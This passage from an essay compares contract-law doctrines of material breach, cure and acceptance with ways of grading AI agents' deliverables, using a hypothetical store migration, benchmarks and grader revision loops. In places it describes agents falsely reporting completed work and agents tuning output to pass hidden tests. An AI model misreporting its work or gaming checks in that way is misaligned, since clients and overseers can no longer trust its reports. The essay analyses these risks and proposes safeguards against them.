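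| How much of the expected benefit the client loses | Little: 60 products are harder to sell | Most of it, if customers normally pay by card |
| How well compensation can make up for the loss | Well: $300 buys the repair | Less well: $900 buys the repair, but lost sales are hard to prove |
| How much the provider forfeits if the breach is material | Payment for a store that is nearly all usable | Payment for a store that one repair would make usable |
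| How likely the provider is to correct the failure | Very likely, since the script lists the 60 products | Depends on whether the provider knows the cause |
| Whether the provider acted in good faith | A careless report of success counts against it | The same |

No single item on the list decides whether a breach is material. In one of the Restatement's examples, a builder finishes a $250,000 supermarket but, angry about an unrelated dispute, refuses to build a compressor cover that another builder could supply for $300. Although the refusal is deliberate and in bad faith, the breach is not material, and the builder can claim the unpaid $40,000 less damages. This is more lenient than Cardozo's remark about willful builders, and courts differ in how they treat deliberate breaches.

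This flexibility means the parties cannot be sure whether a defect is material until a court decides. A construction law treatise on the law firm Faegre Drinker's website quotes the legal scholar Andersen, who in 1988 called materiality, as lawyers usually understand it, "inexorably obscure".

A client who wrongly treats a defect as a material breach can end up in breach itself. In *Walker & Co. v. Harrison* (1957), a Michigan dry cleaner rented a neon sign with maintenance included. Somebody hit the sign with a tomato, rust appeared on it, and the sign company was slow to clean it despite repeated calls. The dry cleaner stopped paying rent. The court held that the delay was not a material breach, so the dry cleaner had broken the contract. In the opinion, as excerpted by Chicago-Kent College of Law, the court warned that deciding for oneself that the other side's breach is material is "fraught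 with peril". The shop would take the same risk if it canceled the contract over the 60 photographs. In version A it should pay and claim the cost of the repair, or withhold only that cost if the contract or local law allows it.

### Purpose and percentage

Two English cases about defective work had different outcomes. In *Hoenig v Isaacs* (1952), a decorator agreed to decorate and furnish a flat for £750. A bookcase and a wardrobe were faulty and would cost about £55 to repair, or 7 percent of the price. The client refused to pay the remaining £350. The Court of Appeal held that the decorator had substantially performed, so the client had to pay the balance less the cost of the repairs. One of the judges, Lord Justice Somervell, thought the case was near the borderline.

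In *Bolton v Mahadeva* (1972), a contractor installed central heating for £560. The house stayed cold, the heat was uneven and the system gave off fumes. Repairs would cost £174, or 31 percent of the price, and the contractor refused to make them. The Court of Appeal held that he was owed nothing. Lord Justice Sachs stressed that the system was generally ineffective for its primary purpose, as well as shoddy in many details. In 1983 the Law Commission, which advises on reforming English law, criticized this result because it lets a client keep something of value without paying for it.

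*Bolton* had both the larger repair bill and the more serious loss of function, so comparing the two cases does not show which mattered more. The Restatement separates them more clearly in its commentary, which accepts that the ratio of the loss to the price may be significant but rejects any simple rule based on it. In one example, a seller of land fails to pave a street as promised. The buyer could have the stretch in front of his lot paved for $500 but still could not reach the lot by a paved road, so the failure is material. In another, a buyer receives a machine without an attachment it needs to run. The buyer generally does not have to pay for the machine alone, though a court must consider whether the attachment is easy to get elsewhere.

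The repair would cost 5 percent of the price in version A and 15 percent in version B. As a share of the price, neither is far from the £55 repair in *Hoenig*, and both are well below the £174 repair in *Bolton*. The provider would have a reasonable claim to payment in both versions on percentages alone, but the versions differ in how well the work serves its purpose. In version A, the shop has a store that sells 2,000 products, 60 of them badly. In version B, customers can read the catalog but mostly can't buy from it, which is close to having a heating system that doesn't heat the house.

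A court would therefore probably find substantial performance in version A and a material breach in version B. The provider's best argument in version B is the machine attachment. If any competent programmer could connect the card payments on Saturday morning for $900, the shop's loss is small and temporary, and losing the whole $6,000 would be out of proportion to it. That argument weakens each day that nobody can find the fault.

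### Why goods and buildings differ

Cardozo reasoned that rejected goods can go back to the seller but a house cannot go back to the builder, and the Restatement's commentary gives the same reason for the harsher rule on goods. The commentary adds that how much the seller or builder stands to lose from rejection depends on the facts. A seller has more to lose if it made the goods specially for one buyer or spent a lot on shipping them, while a builder has less to lose if it has already received most of the price in stages.

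Lawyers call the builder's loss a forfeiture. A forfeiture occurs when a party loses its right to payment or other compensation after relying substantially on the deal, for example by preparing or performing. A Pennsylvania court took this definition from the Restatement in *Acme Markets v. Federal Armored Express* (1994), which is included in Open Casebook's *Performance and breach*. Courts are lenient toward nearly finished work largely to avoid forfeiture.

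In *Breach and Remedy for the Tender of Nonconforming Goods Under the Uniform Commercial Code* (1978), the legal scholar George Priest examined which remedy leaves the buyer and seller with the smallest combined loss. If the buyer rejects the goods, they go back to the seller, who may be better placed to repair or resell them, but somebody has to pay for the transport and the new sale. If the buyer keeps the goods and claims damages, a court has to work out how much less they are worth to this buyer, and it may get that wrong. A right to reject also invites opportunism, since a buyer can use a small fault to escape the contract after the market price falls, or threaten to reject in order to get a discount.

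On this view, rejecting the whole store in version A would usually be wasteful. The store is valuable to the shop but worth almost nothing to anybody else, and $300 would complete it. If the shop discarded it and paid another provider $6,000 to start again, the two sides together would lose far more than the fault cost them. The shop may still be tempted to reject the store if the price of agent work falls quickly, since after signing at $6,000 it may find somebody offering the same migration for $2,000 by Friday.

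### Whether the reasons fit agents

The waste depends on the cost of redoing the work. If the provider's agent can repeat the whole migration overnight for $50 of computing, rejecting the store wastes about $50. The provider has also spent little in reliance on the contract, so it would forfeit less than a builder would. In that case, refusing to pay until the store meets all 12 requirements does little harm, as long as the agent gets another chance.

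The second chance matters a great deal. If the agent meets each requirement 97 percent of the time, and a failure on one does not make failure on another more or less likely, its chance of meeting all 12 is

0.97¹² ≈ 0.69.

With two attempts at the whole job, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 91 percent, and with three it is 97 percent. This assumes the attempts are independent and the check is always correct. But an agent may misunderstand a requirement in the same way every time, so the list of faults from the first attempt may help it more than another attempt.

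The strict standard is expensive if the provider can't correct its work. A provider that gets the full price 69 percent of the time and nothing otherwise would have to charge about $8,650 to receive $6,000 on average. Judge Posner reasoned the same way about the factory siding in the opinion reprinted in Open Casebook's *Performance and Breach*. If the provider can try a second time at little cost, the price falls to about $6,620.

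Some agent work is expensive to repeat. The provider may have paid specialists to clean the shop's old data, bought licenses for the job or had staff supervise the agent for a week. Custom work can't be resold, so a provider refused payment over a small fault would lose all that money. The provider is then in a position like a builder's, and the case for leniency applies again. It is also unclear how a court would treat a provider whose costs were low only because it had spent years developing its agent. The Restatement's definition concerns reliance on this particular deal, which would seem to exclude most of that development.

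Repeating a job can also do damage. An agent that has emailed 2,000 customers cannot unsend the messages, and a second migration might overwrite orders that came in after the first. Even when a second attempt doesn't cause this kind of damage, it may break something that already worked, so repairing only the 60 photographs is usually safer than starting again.

The main legal argument for leniency doesn't apply to benchmark scores, because the agent has no money to lose and nobody forfeits payment when an attempt scores zero. A researcher can still have good reasons to give credit for incomplete work, depending on what the score is for. For example, partial credit can show a developer whether a new version is improving when every attempt would otherwise score zero.

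### Four ways to score the same store

#### All-or-nothing

The simplest scoring rule passes a deliverable only if it meets every criterion. It resembles perfect tender, and it suits a client who wants to use the work without checking it first. The rule becomes harsher as the list of criteria grows. The agent that meets all 12 requirements 69 percent of the time would meet all the items on a list of 50 only 22 percent of the time, even though it is just as reliable on each item. To have a 95 percent chance of meeting all 12, it would need to meet each one about 99.6 percent of the time.

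Real failures often occur together, because a single mistake, such as a wrong password, can break several features at once. When they do, more attempts are perfect than the calculation predicts, and the imperfect ones are worse. Comparing pass rates on two lists therefore requires knowing the length of each list and roughly how the failures cluster.

#### A threshold

A grader can instead pass any work that meets enough of the criteria. If 11 of the 12 are enough, the same agent passes 95 percent of the time. Like substantial performance, this threshold tolerates small faults, but it ignores whether a fault defeats the purpose of the work. The stores in versions A and B both pass because each meets 11 requirements, even though the checkout in version B doesn't work.

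A lenient threshold can be hard to meet. When the evaluation group METR had maintainers review agents' code, scores fell by roughly half even when any code at least 80 percent of the way to a merge counted as a pass.

#### Partial credit

A partial-credit rule adds up what the agent achieved. With equal weights, the agent averages 97 percent, and both versions of the store score 92 percent. The same agent scores 69, 95 or 97 percent depending on which of the three rules is used, so a score means little unless the rule is reported with it.

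Weights can express that some requirements matter more than others. PaperBench, a benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025, asks agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Its rubric for each paper is a tree. The trunk is the whole reproduction, which divides into main results, then into smaller parts, and finally into requirements specific enough for a grader to mark as met or not met. There are 8,316 of these across the 20 papers. Each branch has a weight, and its score is the weighted average of the branches below it:

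*S* = (*w*₁*S*₁ + *w*₂*S*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*S*ₙ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ).

In the shop's tree, the catalog might count for 50 percent of the score, the checkout for 30 percent and everything else for 20 percent. Photographs might make up a fifth of the catalog branch, or 10 percent of the total score, and card payments two thirds of the checkout branch, or 20 percent of the total. Version A then loses the points for photographs and scores 90 percent, while version B loses the points for card payments and scores 80 percent. If the grader instead split the photographs into 2,000 separate items, version A would lose only 3 percent of those 10 points and score 99.7 percent.

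The order is now right, but 80 percent is too high for a store that cannot take card payments. PaperBench has a similar weakness if readers treat its scores as degrees of completion. The agents in the original study earned most of their points for writing code and very few for running it and matching the paper's results. Such scores are useful for measuring progress, but an agent can earn points for parts of the job without achieving its purpose.

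TheAgentCompany, a benchmark from 2024 set in a simulated software company, adds a bonus for finishing. Each task has checkpoints worth points, and the score is

*S* = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × *F*,

where *F* is 1 if the agent passed every checkpoint and 0 if it did not. The best agent in the original study completed 24 percent of the tasks and had an average score of 34.4 percent. The formula implies that it earned about 45 percent of the available points, so the rule pulled its score a long way toward the completion rate.

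If each of the shop's 12 requirements is worth one point, an agent gets about 4 percentage points for each of the first 11 it meets and 54 for the last. Both versions of the store meet 11, so both score 46 percent. This scoring is far harsher than substantial performance, under which the provider in version A would keep nearly all of its price. The bonus makes finishing important, but an agent loses the same amount whether it leaves out a checkout or a photograph.

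#### Essential criteria

Heavier weights can't fully solve this. Failing a requirement lowers the total score by at most that requirement's weight, so if the pass mark is 75 percent, a single failure makes the deliverable fail only when the requirement's weight is above 25 percent. At most three requirements can have that much weight. A store with four essential requirements would need a higher pass mark, and then combinations of trivial faults would start to make it fail too.

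A better method is to make a few criteria essential. The grader checks these first, fails the deliverable if any is missing, and otherwise gives partial credit on the remaining criteria. Anthropic's minimum score for every criterion, described earlier, applied the same idea but made every criterion essential. The shop might choose three: the checkout takes cards, every price is correct, and customers' data stays private. An agent that meets each of them 97 percent of the time passes all three in 91 percent of attempts. That figure falls with each essential criterion added, and if the client marks all 12 as essential, the grading becomes all-or-nothing again.

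Here is how each rule treats the two stores, assuming that the 12 requirements have equal weight except in the tree:

| Rule | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect tender, if the store were goods | The shop may reject it | The shop may reject it |
| Substantial performance | The provider earns the price less compensation | The provider probably does not earn the price until cards work |
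| All-or-nothing | Fail | Fail |
| Threshold of 11 out of 12 | Pass | Pass |
| Equal partial credit | 92% | 92% |
| TheAgentCompany's formula | 46% | 46% |
| Weighted tree | 90% | 80% |
| Essential criteria, then partial credit | Pass, with 92% | Fail |

The last rule comes closest to substantial performance, because it lets the purpose of the job override the count. It is cruder than section 241, since it ignores how easy the fault is to correct and whether the provider was honest. It also requires somebody to decide what is essential before seeing the work, whereas a court decides afterward with all the facts. Deciding beforehand is an advantage for a grader that has to treat thousands of attempts alike. In a contract, the client would need to write the essential criteria as express conditions, because a court might otherwise excuse a failure that seems minor.

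### Thousands of small jobs

Many agents do a stream of small jobs instead of one large one. The shop might hire the provider for a year to have an agent answer 1,000 customer messages a week. Nobody could reasonably demand a week without mistakes, because even an agent that gets 999 of every 1,000 messages right would have one only about 37 percent of the time.

The UCC has a separate rule for goods that arrive in stages. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *"Installment Contract"; Breach* defines an installment contract as one that requires or allows delivery in separate lots for the buyer to accept separately, even if a clause calls each delivery a separate contract. The buyer may reject a lot for defects only if they substantially reduce its value and the seller cannot correct them. If the seller gives adequate assurance that it will correct them, the buyer must accept the lot, unless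 the problem is serious enough to affect the whole contract. According to the *Sales and Leases Outline (First Edition)*, this rule largely brings the common law doctrines of substantial performance and material breach into sales of goods.

The buyer can treat the whole contract as broken only when defects in one or more lots substantially reduce the value of the whole. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-612*, the buyer loses that right and the contract continues if the buyer accepts a defective lot without promptly announcing that it is canceling, sues only over past lots, or demands future ones.

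Answering messages is a service, so this rule would guide the shop and the provider only by analogy, but it still helps them divide the problem into three levels. One wrong answer calls for a correction. A bad week may justify refusing that week's work, and a run of bad weeks may justify ending the contract. The parties can write all three levels into their agreement, with a number for each.

A weekly error limit should allow for chance variation. If the agent's true error rate is 3 percent, a week of 1,000 messages will contain 30 errors on average, but anything from about 20 to 40 is normal. A contract that lets the shop refuse any week's work with more than 30 errors would penalize the provider nearly half the time by chance alone. The shop could set the limit for a single week at 45, for example, and apply a stricter limit to the average over a quarter.

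The number of errors is also a poor guide to how much value a batch has lost. If the provider lists the 30 wrong answers, the shop can correct them and the other 970 keep their full value. If nobody knows which 30 are wrong, somebody has to reread all 1,000, which takes almost 17 hours at a minute each. The errors are also more serious if all 30 affect the same group of customers, such as everyone who asked for a refund, because the service has then failed completely for that group.

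Whether a worker is paid for the good items in a job depends on how useful they are without the bad ones. In one of the Restatement's examples, a contractor agrees to put up ten signs advertising a motel, eight small ones at $100 a year each and two large ones at $400 a year each. He puts up only seven small signs and one large one. If each sign works without the others, he earns $1,100 a year. But if the signs are meant to count down the miles to the motel and the gaps spoil the effect, he earns nothing under the contract for the eight he built.

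Customer messages are mostly like the separate signs, while steps in one long task, such as the entries in a set of accounts that must balance, are more like the series. Half-finished items often earn nothing either. In another Restatement example, a contractor agrees to drive 10,000 logs down a river at one cent per log per mile. He delivers 5,763 and leaves 4,237 on the banks. He can recover $5,763 for the logs that arrived, which had traveled an average of 100 miles each, and nothing for the miles the others covered. By the same reasoning, a provider paid per resolved message could not charge for a reply that its agent drafted but never sent.

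## Sending defective work back for correction

A repair costs $300 in version A and $900 in version B, so the shop's obvious next step is to send the store back for correction. The law usually gives the provider at least one chance to correct its work. The details vary, and some matter more when an agent can produce a new draft in minutes.

### The seller's second chance

American sales law has different rules for correcting a delivery before and after the deadline. If the buyer rejects the goods before the deadline, the seller can still correct the delivery in the time that remains, as long as it promptly tells the buyer that it intends to (UCC section 2-508, New York State Senate, *Cure by Seller of Improper Tender or Delivery; Replacement*). For example, if a printer owes a shop 2,000 framed photographs by Friday and delivers them on Wednesday with 60 cracked, the shop can refuse them,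 but the printer has until Friday to bring good ones.

After the deadline, the seller gets a "further reasonable time" only if it had reasonable grounds to believe that the buyer would accept the goods, perhaps at a discount. Without this extra time, a buyer who regretted the deal could wait until the last hour, point to a scratch and leave the seller no time to fix it.

A seller's chance to correct defects doesn't last forever. In *Ramirez v. Autosport* (1982), the Supreme Court of New Jersey held that a couple could cancel their purchase of a new camper van. On delivery day, the van had scratched paint and no electric or sewer hookups. Eleven days later, its windows were open and its cushions were soaked. When the dealer later invited the couple to collect it, they waited an hour and a half and then left. The court said that a buyer may cancel even over small defects if the seller fails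 to correct them, and that the dealer had to prove it had corrected these.

A buyer does not always have to accept a correction. In 1967 Alfred Smith bought a new Chevrolet that stalled less than a mile from the showroom and could soon barely move. He stopped payment on his check that evening. The dealer replaced the transmission with one from another car in its showroom, but Smith refused to take the car back. The Superior Court of New Jersey ruled for him in *Zabriskie Chevrolet, Inc. v. Smith* (1968). It found that the dealer had no reasonable grounds to expect him to accept the car, since the dealer's own checklist of more than 70 items recorded that it had inspected the transmission and road-tested the car. The court also found that Smith had not agreed to buy a car with a transmission "of unknown lineage". It added that people buy a new car partly for peace of mind, and that once a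 defect shakes their faith in the car, it loses its value to them.

A provider whose agent marks every requirement as met without checking is much like the dealer. But the "shaken faith" argument is weaker in version A, because the shop can run its script on all 2,000 pages after the repair, whereas Smith could not take a transmission apart. The argument would be stronger if the agent had exposed customers' addresses, because the shop could not easily confirm that there were no other leaks. The repair must also supply what the provider promised, so 60 stock pictures of similar products would not qualify.

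### Correction under other rules

The shop's contract is probably for services, so section 2-508 does not apply to it directly, but the common law reaches a similar result. Under the Restatement, an uncured material breach suspends the client's duty to pay, and the contract ends only if the breach stays uncured for too long. In version B, the shop could therefore withhold payment on Friday night, but it probably could not cancel before giving the provider a reasonable time to fix the checkout. It could cancel sooner if the delay would defeat the purpose of the deal, for example because the shop's biggest sale of the year started on Saturday.

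Under article 37 of the 1980 United Nations sales convention, a seller that delivers early may correct defects up to the delivery date if doing so doesn't cause the buyer unreasonable inconvenience or expense. Article 48 extends this right beyond that date if the seller pays for the correction and doesn't delay unreasonably. The buyer can still claim damages for any loss that remains after the correction. UNCITRAL's digest of decisions (2004) describes a French case about a secondhand hangar that needed two repairs. The buyer received 10 percent of the sale value because delivery was late and the buyer had to arrange the transport.

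Article 48 also lets the seller find out whether it can go ahead with a correction by telling the buyer when it will finish. If the buyer doesn't answer within a reasonable time, it can't use any remedy inconsistent with the correction until that date. A notice that gives no time does not have this effect.

Courts disagree about whether a buyer must let the seller fix a defect serious enough to end the contract. According to UNCITRAL, some let the buyer end the contract immediately, while others require the buyer to give the seller a chance to fix the defect first. The CISG Advisory Council (2020), a private group of legal scholars who interpret the convention, mostly sides with the seller. In its view, unusable goods end the seller's right to correct only if the seller cannot fix them in time. One failed repair is not enough to end that right, but repeated attempts can be if they result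 from obviously unprofessional work. A loss of trust can also end it, but only if a reasonable person in the buyer's position would have lost trust too.

The German rules on works contracts, which suit the shop's bargain, give the client more control over the timing. IHK's *Law on Works Contracts in Germany*, a guide from a chamber of commerce, explains that these rules cover buildings and intangible works such as building plans, while sales law covers movable goods made to order. Under the German Civil Code's *Contract to produce a work and similar contracts*, the contractor chooses whether to repair the work or redo it, and pays for either. If the contractor doesn't correct the defect within a reasonable period set by the client, the client can have it fixed at the contractor's expense and demand the money in advance. The shop could give the provider until Tuesday to add the photographs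 and, if they were still missing, hire somebody else for $300 and charge the provider.

For goods, the German Civil Code, in a translation published by the Federal Ministry of Justice, treats a repair as having failed after the second unsuccessful attempt, unless the circumstances suggest otherwise. A consumer may be able to end the contract sooner, without giving the trader a further period to fix the defect, if a defect appears despite the trader's attempt to correct it.

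Builders and their clients use a punch list, a list of small things left to finish or correct. The American Institute of Architects (AIA) standard form, *General Conditions of the Contract for Construction* (2017), calls a building substantially complete when the owner can use it for its intended purpose. Under the form, the contractor then lists what remains, and the architect's certificate sets the time for finishing it. AIA Contract Documents' *Instructions* tell the architect to estimate the cost too. AIA Contract Documents describes a final inspection, followed by the contractor's last application for payment.

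### Four questions for the contract

Any correction rule has to specify how many attempts the provider gets, how long it has, who pays and how it learns what is wrong.

| Rule | Attempts | Time | Who pays | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCC, before the deadline | No fixed number | Until the deadline | Seller | Seller announces that it will correct |
| UCC, after the deadline | No fixed number | A further reasonable time, if the seller reasonably expected acceptance | Seller | The same |
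| UN convention, after the delivery date | No fixed number, and one failure does not end the right | Without unreasonable delay | Seller | Buyer describes the defect; seller can propose a date |
| German works contracts | No fixed number | A reasonable period set by the client | Contractor | Client demands correction |
| AIA building form | No fixed number | The time in the certificate | Contractor | Punch list |

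The last column also depends on the client. Under section 2-605 of the UCC, a buyer rejecting goods cannot later rely on a defect it failed to mention if a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defect and the seller could have corrected it in time. Article 39 of the UN convention requires the buyer to specify the nature of the defect within a reasonable time, and within two years at most. A shop with a list of 60 product numbers would give poor notice if it wrote only "The photographs are wrong." The building form puts more of the burden on the contractor, which writes the first list and remains responsible for anything it leaves out.

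For the shop, a clause that answers all four questions could be short:

> If the work fails any requirement, the shop will send a list of the failures within one business day. The provider may correct them twice, at its own cost, and must finish by 5 p.m. the following Wednesday. The shop will repeat all its tests after each correction.

The CISG Advisory Council expects a buyer to examine goods again after a repair and to give a new notice if they are still defective.

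### An agent's revision loop

Anthropic's Outcomes feature automates this kind of correction. It works in five steps:

1. The client writes a description of the deliverable, which the agent works from, and a rubric for the grader.
2. The agent produces a draft.
3. The platform starts a separate grader, which sees the draft and the rubric but not the agent's reasoning.
4. The grader decides whether the draft meets each criterion, and the platform passes its explanation to the agent.
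5. The agent revises the draft and the platform grades it again. This continues until the draft passes or the loop reaches a cap on rounds, which is 3 by default and 20 at most.

Unlike in the sprint contracts described earlier, the agents don't negotiate the criteria. The client can also send the agent messages while it works.

*Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026) describes an agent that had to write a one-page brief on the economics of fast chargers for electric cars, covering seven topics and quoting its sources word for word. The grader opened every source and searched for each quotation. It rejected the first draft because a section on electricity charges had no figures and because the agent had taken a charging company's loss from a news site, when the rubric required the company's own annual or quarterly report to the US securities regulator. The grader also rejected the second draft,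 which used a press release the company had filed with the regulator instead of one of those reports. It approved the third draft, and the whole process took about 13 minutes.

The agent's original instructions asked only for the economics of a named operator, so the news site would have satisfied them. According to Nowicki and Bhat, a grader usually fails by approving everything, and a rubric that requires it to produce evidence corrects this. They also advise telling the grader what to ignore, since it may otherwise keep sending work back over style.

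Each round ends with one of five results, whose legal counterparts are only analogies:

| Result | What happens next | Nearest legal counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | The work stops | The goods pass inspection |
| Needs revision | The agent starts another round | The client rejects the work and allows a correction |
| Maximum iterations reached | The agent gets one last turn to acknowledge the result, with no more grading | The attempts have run out |
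| Failed | The work stops because the rubric does not fit the deliverable | The specification contradicts itself |
| Interrupted | The client can set a new goal | The client halts the job |

The grader's explanation serves as the notice of defects, and the cap limits the number of attempts. The cap doesn't limit time, so a client with a Friday deadline has to track the time and interrupt the agent if necessary. The biggest difference from the law is who pays for corrections. A shop owner who rents the tool pays for every round, including those needed only because the agent made a mistake. If the owner instead hires a provider for a fixed price, the provider bears that cost.

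A provider can also run the whole loop before it hands anything over. The rejected drafts are then not a breach, because the shop never receives them. The right to cure becomes relevant only after the provider has tendered the store and the shop has found a fault. If the loop ends with "maximum iterations reached", the provider still owes the same work and may have to assign a person to it.

### What a correction round is worth

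Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that in the company's tests, agents using Outcomes succeeded more often than agents in an ordinary prompting loop. The difference was as much as 10 points, and harder problems benefited most. Success rose by 8.4 percent for Word documents and 10.1 percent for PowerPoint files. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and the announcement doesn't give the number of rounds or the added cost. They suggest a useful gain, but not one large enough to make a weak agent reliable.

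The Remote Labor Index now uses a similar loop. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were too optimistic about their own work, so it added a critic that opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the deliverable with the brief, as a demanding client would. The worker revises until the critic approves the work or the project reaches its budget of $50, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, which costs more to run. The Center reports that the loop improved results, but it didn't publish scores with and without it.

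Corrections from people may help more. Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, tested agents on 322 simple jobs that its clients had already paid freelancers to do. Nine in ten had budgets of $10 to $200. For each job, an experienced freelancer wrote 5 to 20 pass-or-fail criteria, graded the agent's work, told the agent what to fix and graded the revision. A job counted as complete only if it met every criterion. Feedback raised completion rates by up to 70 percent over agents working alone. The wording suggests a relative increase, which would mean, for example, a rise from 40 to 68 percent. In *Towards Real-World Evaluation of Agentic Work in Freelance Marketplaces*, Terzolo, Yi and colleagues also had agents revise real writing jobs in response to human feedback.

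Some of Upwork's gain may come from freelancers filling gaps in the instructions. In one published example, the client wanted a medical blog post and planned to supply the topic later. The criteria required a particular title and a particular doctor's name, but the job post included neither. Even a well-written post would fail at first without those details, then pass once the freelancer supplied them. Upwork also has a commercial interest in showing that agents need freelancers, and the completion rates do not account for the cost of the freelancers' time.

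### One attempt or several

A benchmark that allows one attempt measures how often an agent gets the job right the first time. A client who can send work back cares more about how often the job eventually succeeds, how long that takes and what it costs. In the file-transfer experiment described earlier, for example, 29 of 56 ordinary jobs succeeded only after a failed first try, and the first failure stayed on record.

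The two measures can rank agents differently. Suppose one agent passes 60 percent of jobs on the first draft and 65 percent by the third, while another passes 40 percent and then 85 percent. The first agent would score higher on a one-attempt benchmark and would suit a client who needs an answer immediately, or a job that nobody can undo, such as sending emails. The shop would do better with the second agent because it has time for corrections before Friday.

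A score should therefore come with the number of rounds, the cost and the source of the feedback. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 completed 15.8 percent of projects with a budget of $150 per project, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3 percent with $50. If both had spent their full budgets, each acceptable deliverable would have cost about $950 from Fable 5 and $600 from Opus 4.8. Actual spending was lower because many projects finished under budget. Fable 5 is clearly more capable, but the completion percentages alone don't show which model produces acceptable work for less money.

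If a benchmark tells an agent which hidden tests it failed after each attempt, the agent can adjust its work to pass those tests without improving anything else. A fairer design takes feedback from one grader and the final score from another. Reporting the pass rate after every round, starting with the first draft, would let readers distinguish an agent's initial skill from its ability to use criticism.

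### Repeated grading and false passes

If a grader wrongly rejects a draft in a revision loop, the result is usually another round of revision, but if it wrongly passes a defective draft, the loop ends with the defects still in place. Each additional draft gives the grader another chance to pass defective work.

Suppose the grader wrongly passes a defective draft with probability *f*, its errors are independent, and the agent never fixes the defect. The chance of a false pass within *n* drafts is

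1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If *f* is 10 percent, the chance is 27 percent after 3 drafts, 41 percent after 5 and 88 percent after 20. A grader that seems fairly strict on a single draft will almost certainly approve a defective one eventually if the agent can keep submitting.

Real agents do fix things, which lowers the risk. The next table starts with a defective first draft and assumes that the grader always passes good work:

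| Chance that a revision fixes the defect | False pass within 3 drafts | Within 5 | Within 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27% | 41% | 88% |
| 20% | 22% | 29% | 36% |
| 50% | 17% | 18% | 18% |

A high cap on revision rounds does little harm when the agent is making progress, because most jobs finish in the first few rounds, but it is risky when the agent can't do the job. Suppose 100 first drafts are defective. The agent can never fix 20 of them, and each revision has a 50 percent chance of fixing any of the other 80. Suppose also that the checker passes every sound draft and 10 percent of defective ones. Of the drafts that pass in the second round, after one revision, 13 percent are defective. That share rises to 33 percent in the fifth round and 93 percent in the tenth, because by then the agent can't fix nearly any of the drafts that remain. A client should therefore be suspicious of work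 that passes after many failures.

The grader's errors are not independent from one round to the next either. If it detects a missing photograph, it will probably detect it again in the next round, so an unchanged defect is less likely to get through than the formula predicts. But if the grader can't detect a certain kind of fault, it will pass that fault every time. This is more likely in Outcomes, where the grader runs on the same model as the agent. An agent that revises in response to criticism removes the faults the grader can detect and leaves the others, so its later drafts may be harder to judge correctly than its first.

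Both examples above show signs of false passes. The rubric for the brief on chargers required a loss figure from EVgo's *most recent* annual or quarterly report. EVgo had published reports for 2025 by the time the agent wrote the brief in May 2026, but the grader approved a figure for 2024. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety set budgets that it expected most projects not to use up, so the critic had presumably approved most of the deliverables. People rejected 84 percent of Fable 5's deliverables.

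The most useful safeguard is a check after the loop ends, by someone or something that took no part in it. If the final checker also passes 10 percent of defective work, and its errors are unrelated to the first grader's, the 27 percent risk after three drafts falls to 2.7 percent and the 88 percent risk after twenty falls to 8.8 percent. A second copy of the same grader would help much less. For the shop, the final check could be its own script and a purchase with a real card. If work that fails the final check goes straight back into the loop, the agent gets repeated attempts at the final check too, and the chance that defective work passes it rises with each attempt.

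A low cap on correction rounds also helps, especially if the loop stops when the same fault keeps recurring. Nowicki and Bhat note that an agent that always reaches the cap over the same kind of issue can't act on the feedback, so further rounds waste money. The German two-attempt rule for goods is a sensible starting point for such jobs, and a person should take over after the second failure. That person should see the earlier rejections and check most carefully whatever failed before.

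## When the client has accepted the work

At some point the corrections stop and the client accepts the work. Acceptance changes both sides' legal position even if nobody signs anything, and a client can accept work it has never looked at. The risk of accepting unseen work is greater with an AI agent than with a builder, because an agent can deliver more overnight than a client can read in a month.

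### Three ways to accept

For goods, the rules are in section 2-606 of the UCC, which appears in the New York State Senate's *What Constitutes Acceptance of Goods* (2014). Suppose the printer delivers 2,000 framed photographs and 60 of them are cracked. The shop accepts them if it does any of these things:

- It has a reasonable opportunity to inspect the frames, then tells the printer that they are fine or that it will keep them anyway.
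- It has that opportunity and does not reject the frames in time.
- It acts as their owner, for example by selling them.

The shop needs only an opportunity to inspect, so if it leaves the boxes unopened for months, it has probably accepted the frames. The third route doesn't mention inspection. If the shop rejects the frames and then wrongly sells them, the printer can choose whether to treat the sale as acceptance.

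The shop's contract for the store is probably for services, so these rules apply only by analogy. For services, courts look more generally at what the client did with the work and what it knew at the time. Opening the new store to the public would be strong evidence of acceptance, even though the shop may have to open it to find out whether it works.

### What acceptance changes

Under section 2-607, in the New York State Senate's *Effect of Acceptance; Notice of Breach; Burden of Establishing Breach After Acceptance* (2014), a buyer that has accepted goods must pay the contract price and can no longer reject them. It can still claim compensation for a defect, but it must prove the defect and notify the seller within a reasonable time after it discovers the defect or should have discovered it. A buyer that waits too long loses every remedy.

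The words "should have discovered" matter for agent work because a script can find 60 missing photographs in minutes. A shop that first complained in November about a store delivered in June would therefore have a weak excuse. According to the case notes in OregonLaws' *Effect of acceptance*, whether notice came in time is ordinarily a question of fact, so the outcome is hard to predict. The parties can avoid this uncertainty by agreeing on a notice period that is not manifestly unreasonable.

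The burden of proof is hard to meet because a web store changes every day. By August the shop would have to show that the photographs were missing at delivery and that no employee had deleted them since. A dated copy of its first test results would help.

### Taking acceptance back

A buyer can sometimes revoke its acceptance, which puts it in the same position as if it had rejected the goods. Section 2-608 (New York State Senate, *Revocation of Acceptance in Whole or in Part*, 2014) allows this only if the defect substantially reduces the value of the goods to that buyer. When it accepted the goods, the buyer must also have either reasonably expected a correction that never came, or been unaware of the defect because it was hard to find or the seller's assurances were misleading.

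An agent's false completion claim could be such an assurance. In version A, the message "All 2,000 listings are live with their photographs" might explain why the shop accepted the store without checking. But 60 missing photographs hardly reduce the value of a store with 2,000 products, so the shop probably could not revoke its acceptance, though it could claim compensation. The shop would have a much better case for revoking if the checkout passed every test and then stopped taking cards two weeks later because of a hidden dependency on the old store.

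An honest report protects the provider. A buyer that accepts goods knowing of a defect cannot later revoke its acceptance because of that defect, unless it reasonably assumed the seller would fix it. If the report lists the 60 products and the shop accepts the store anyway, the shop cannot claim the fault was hidden.

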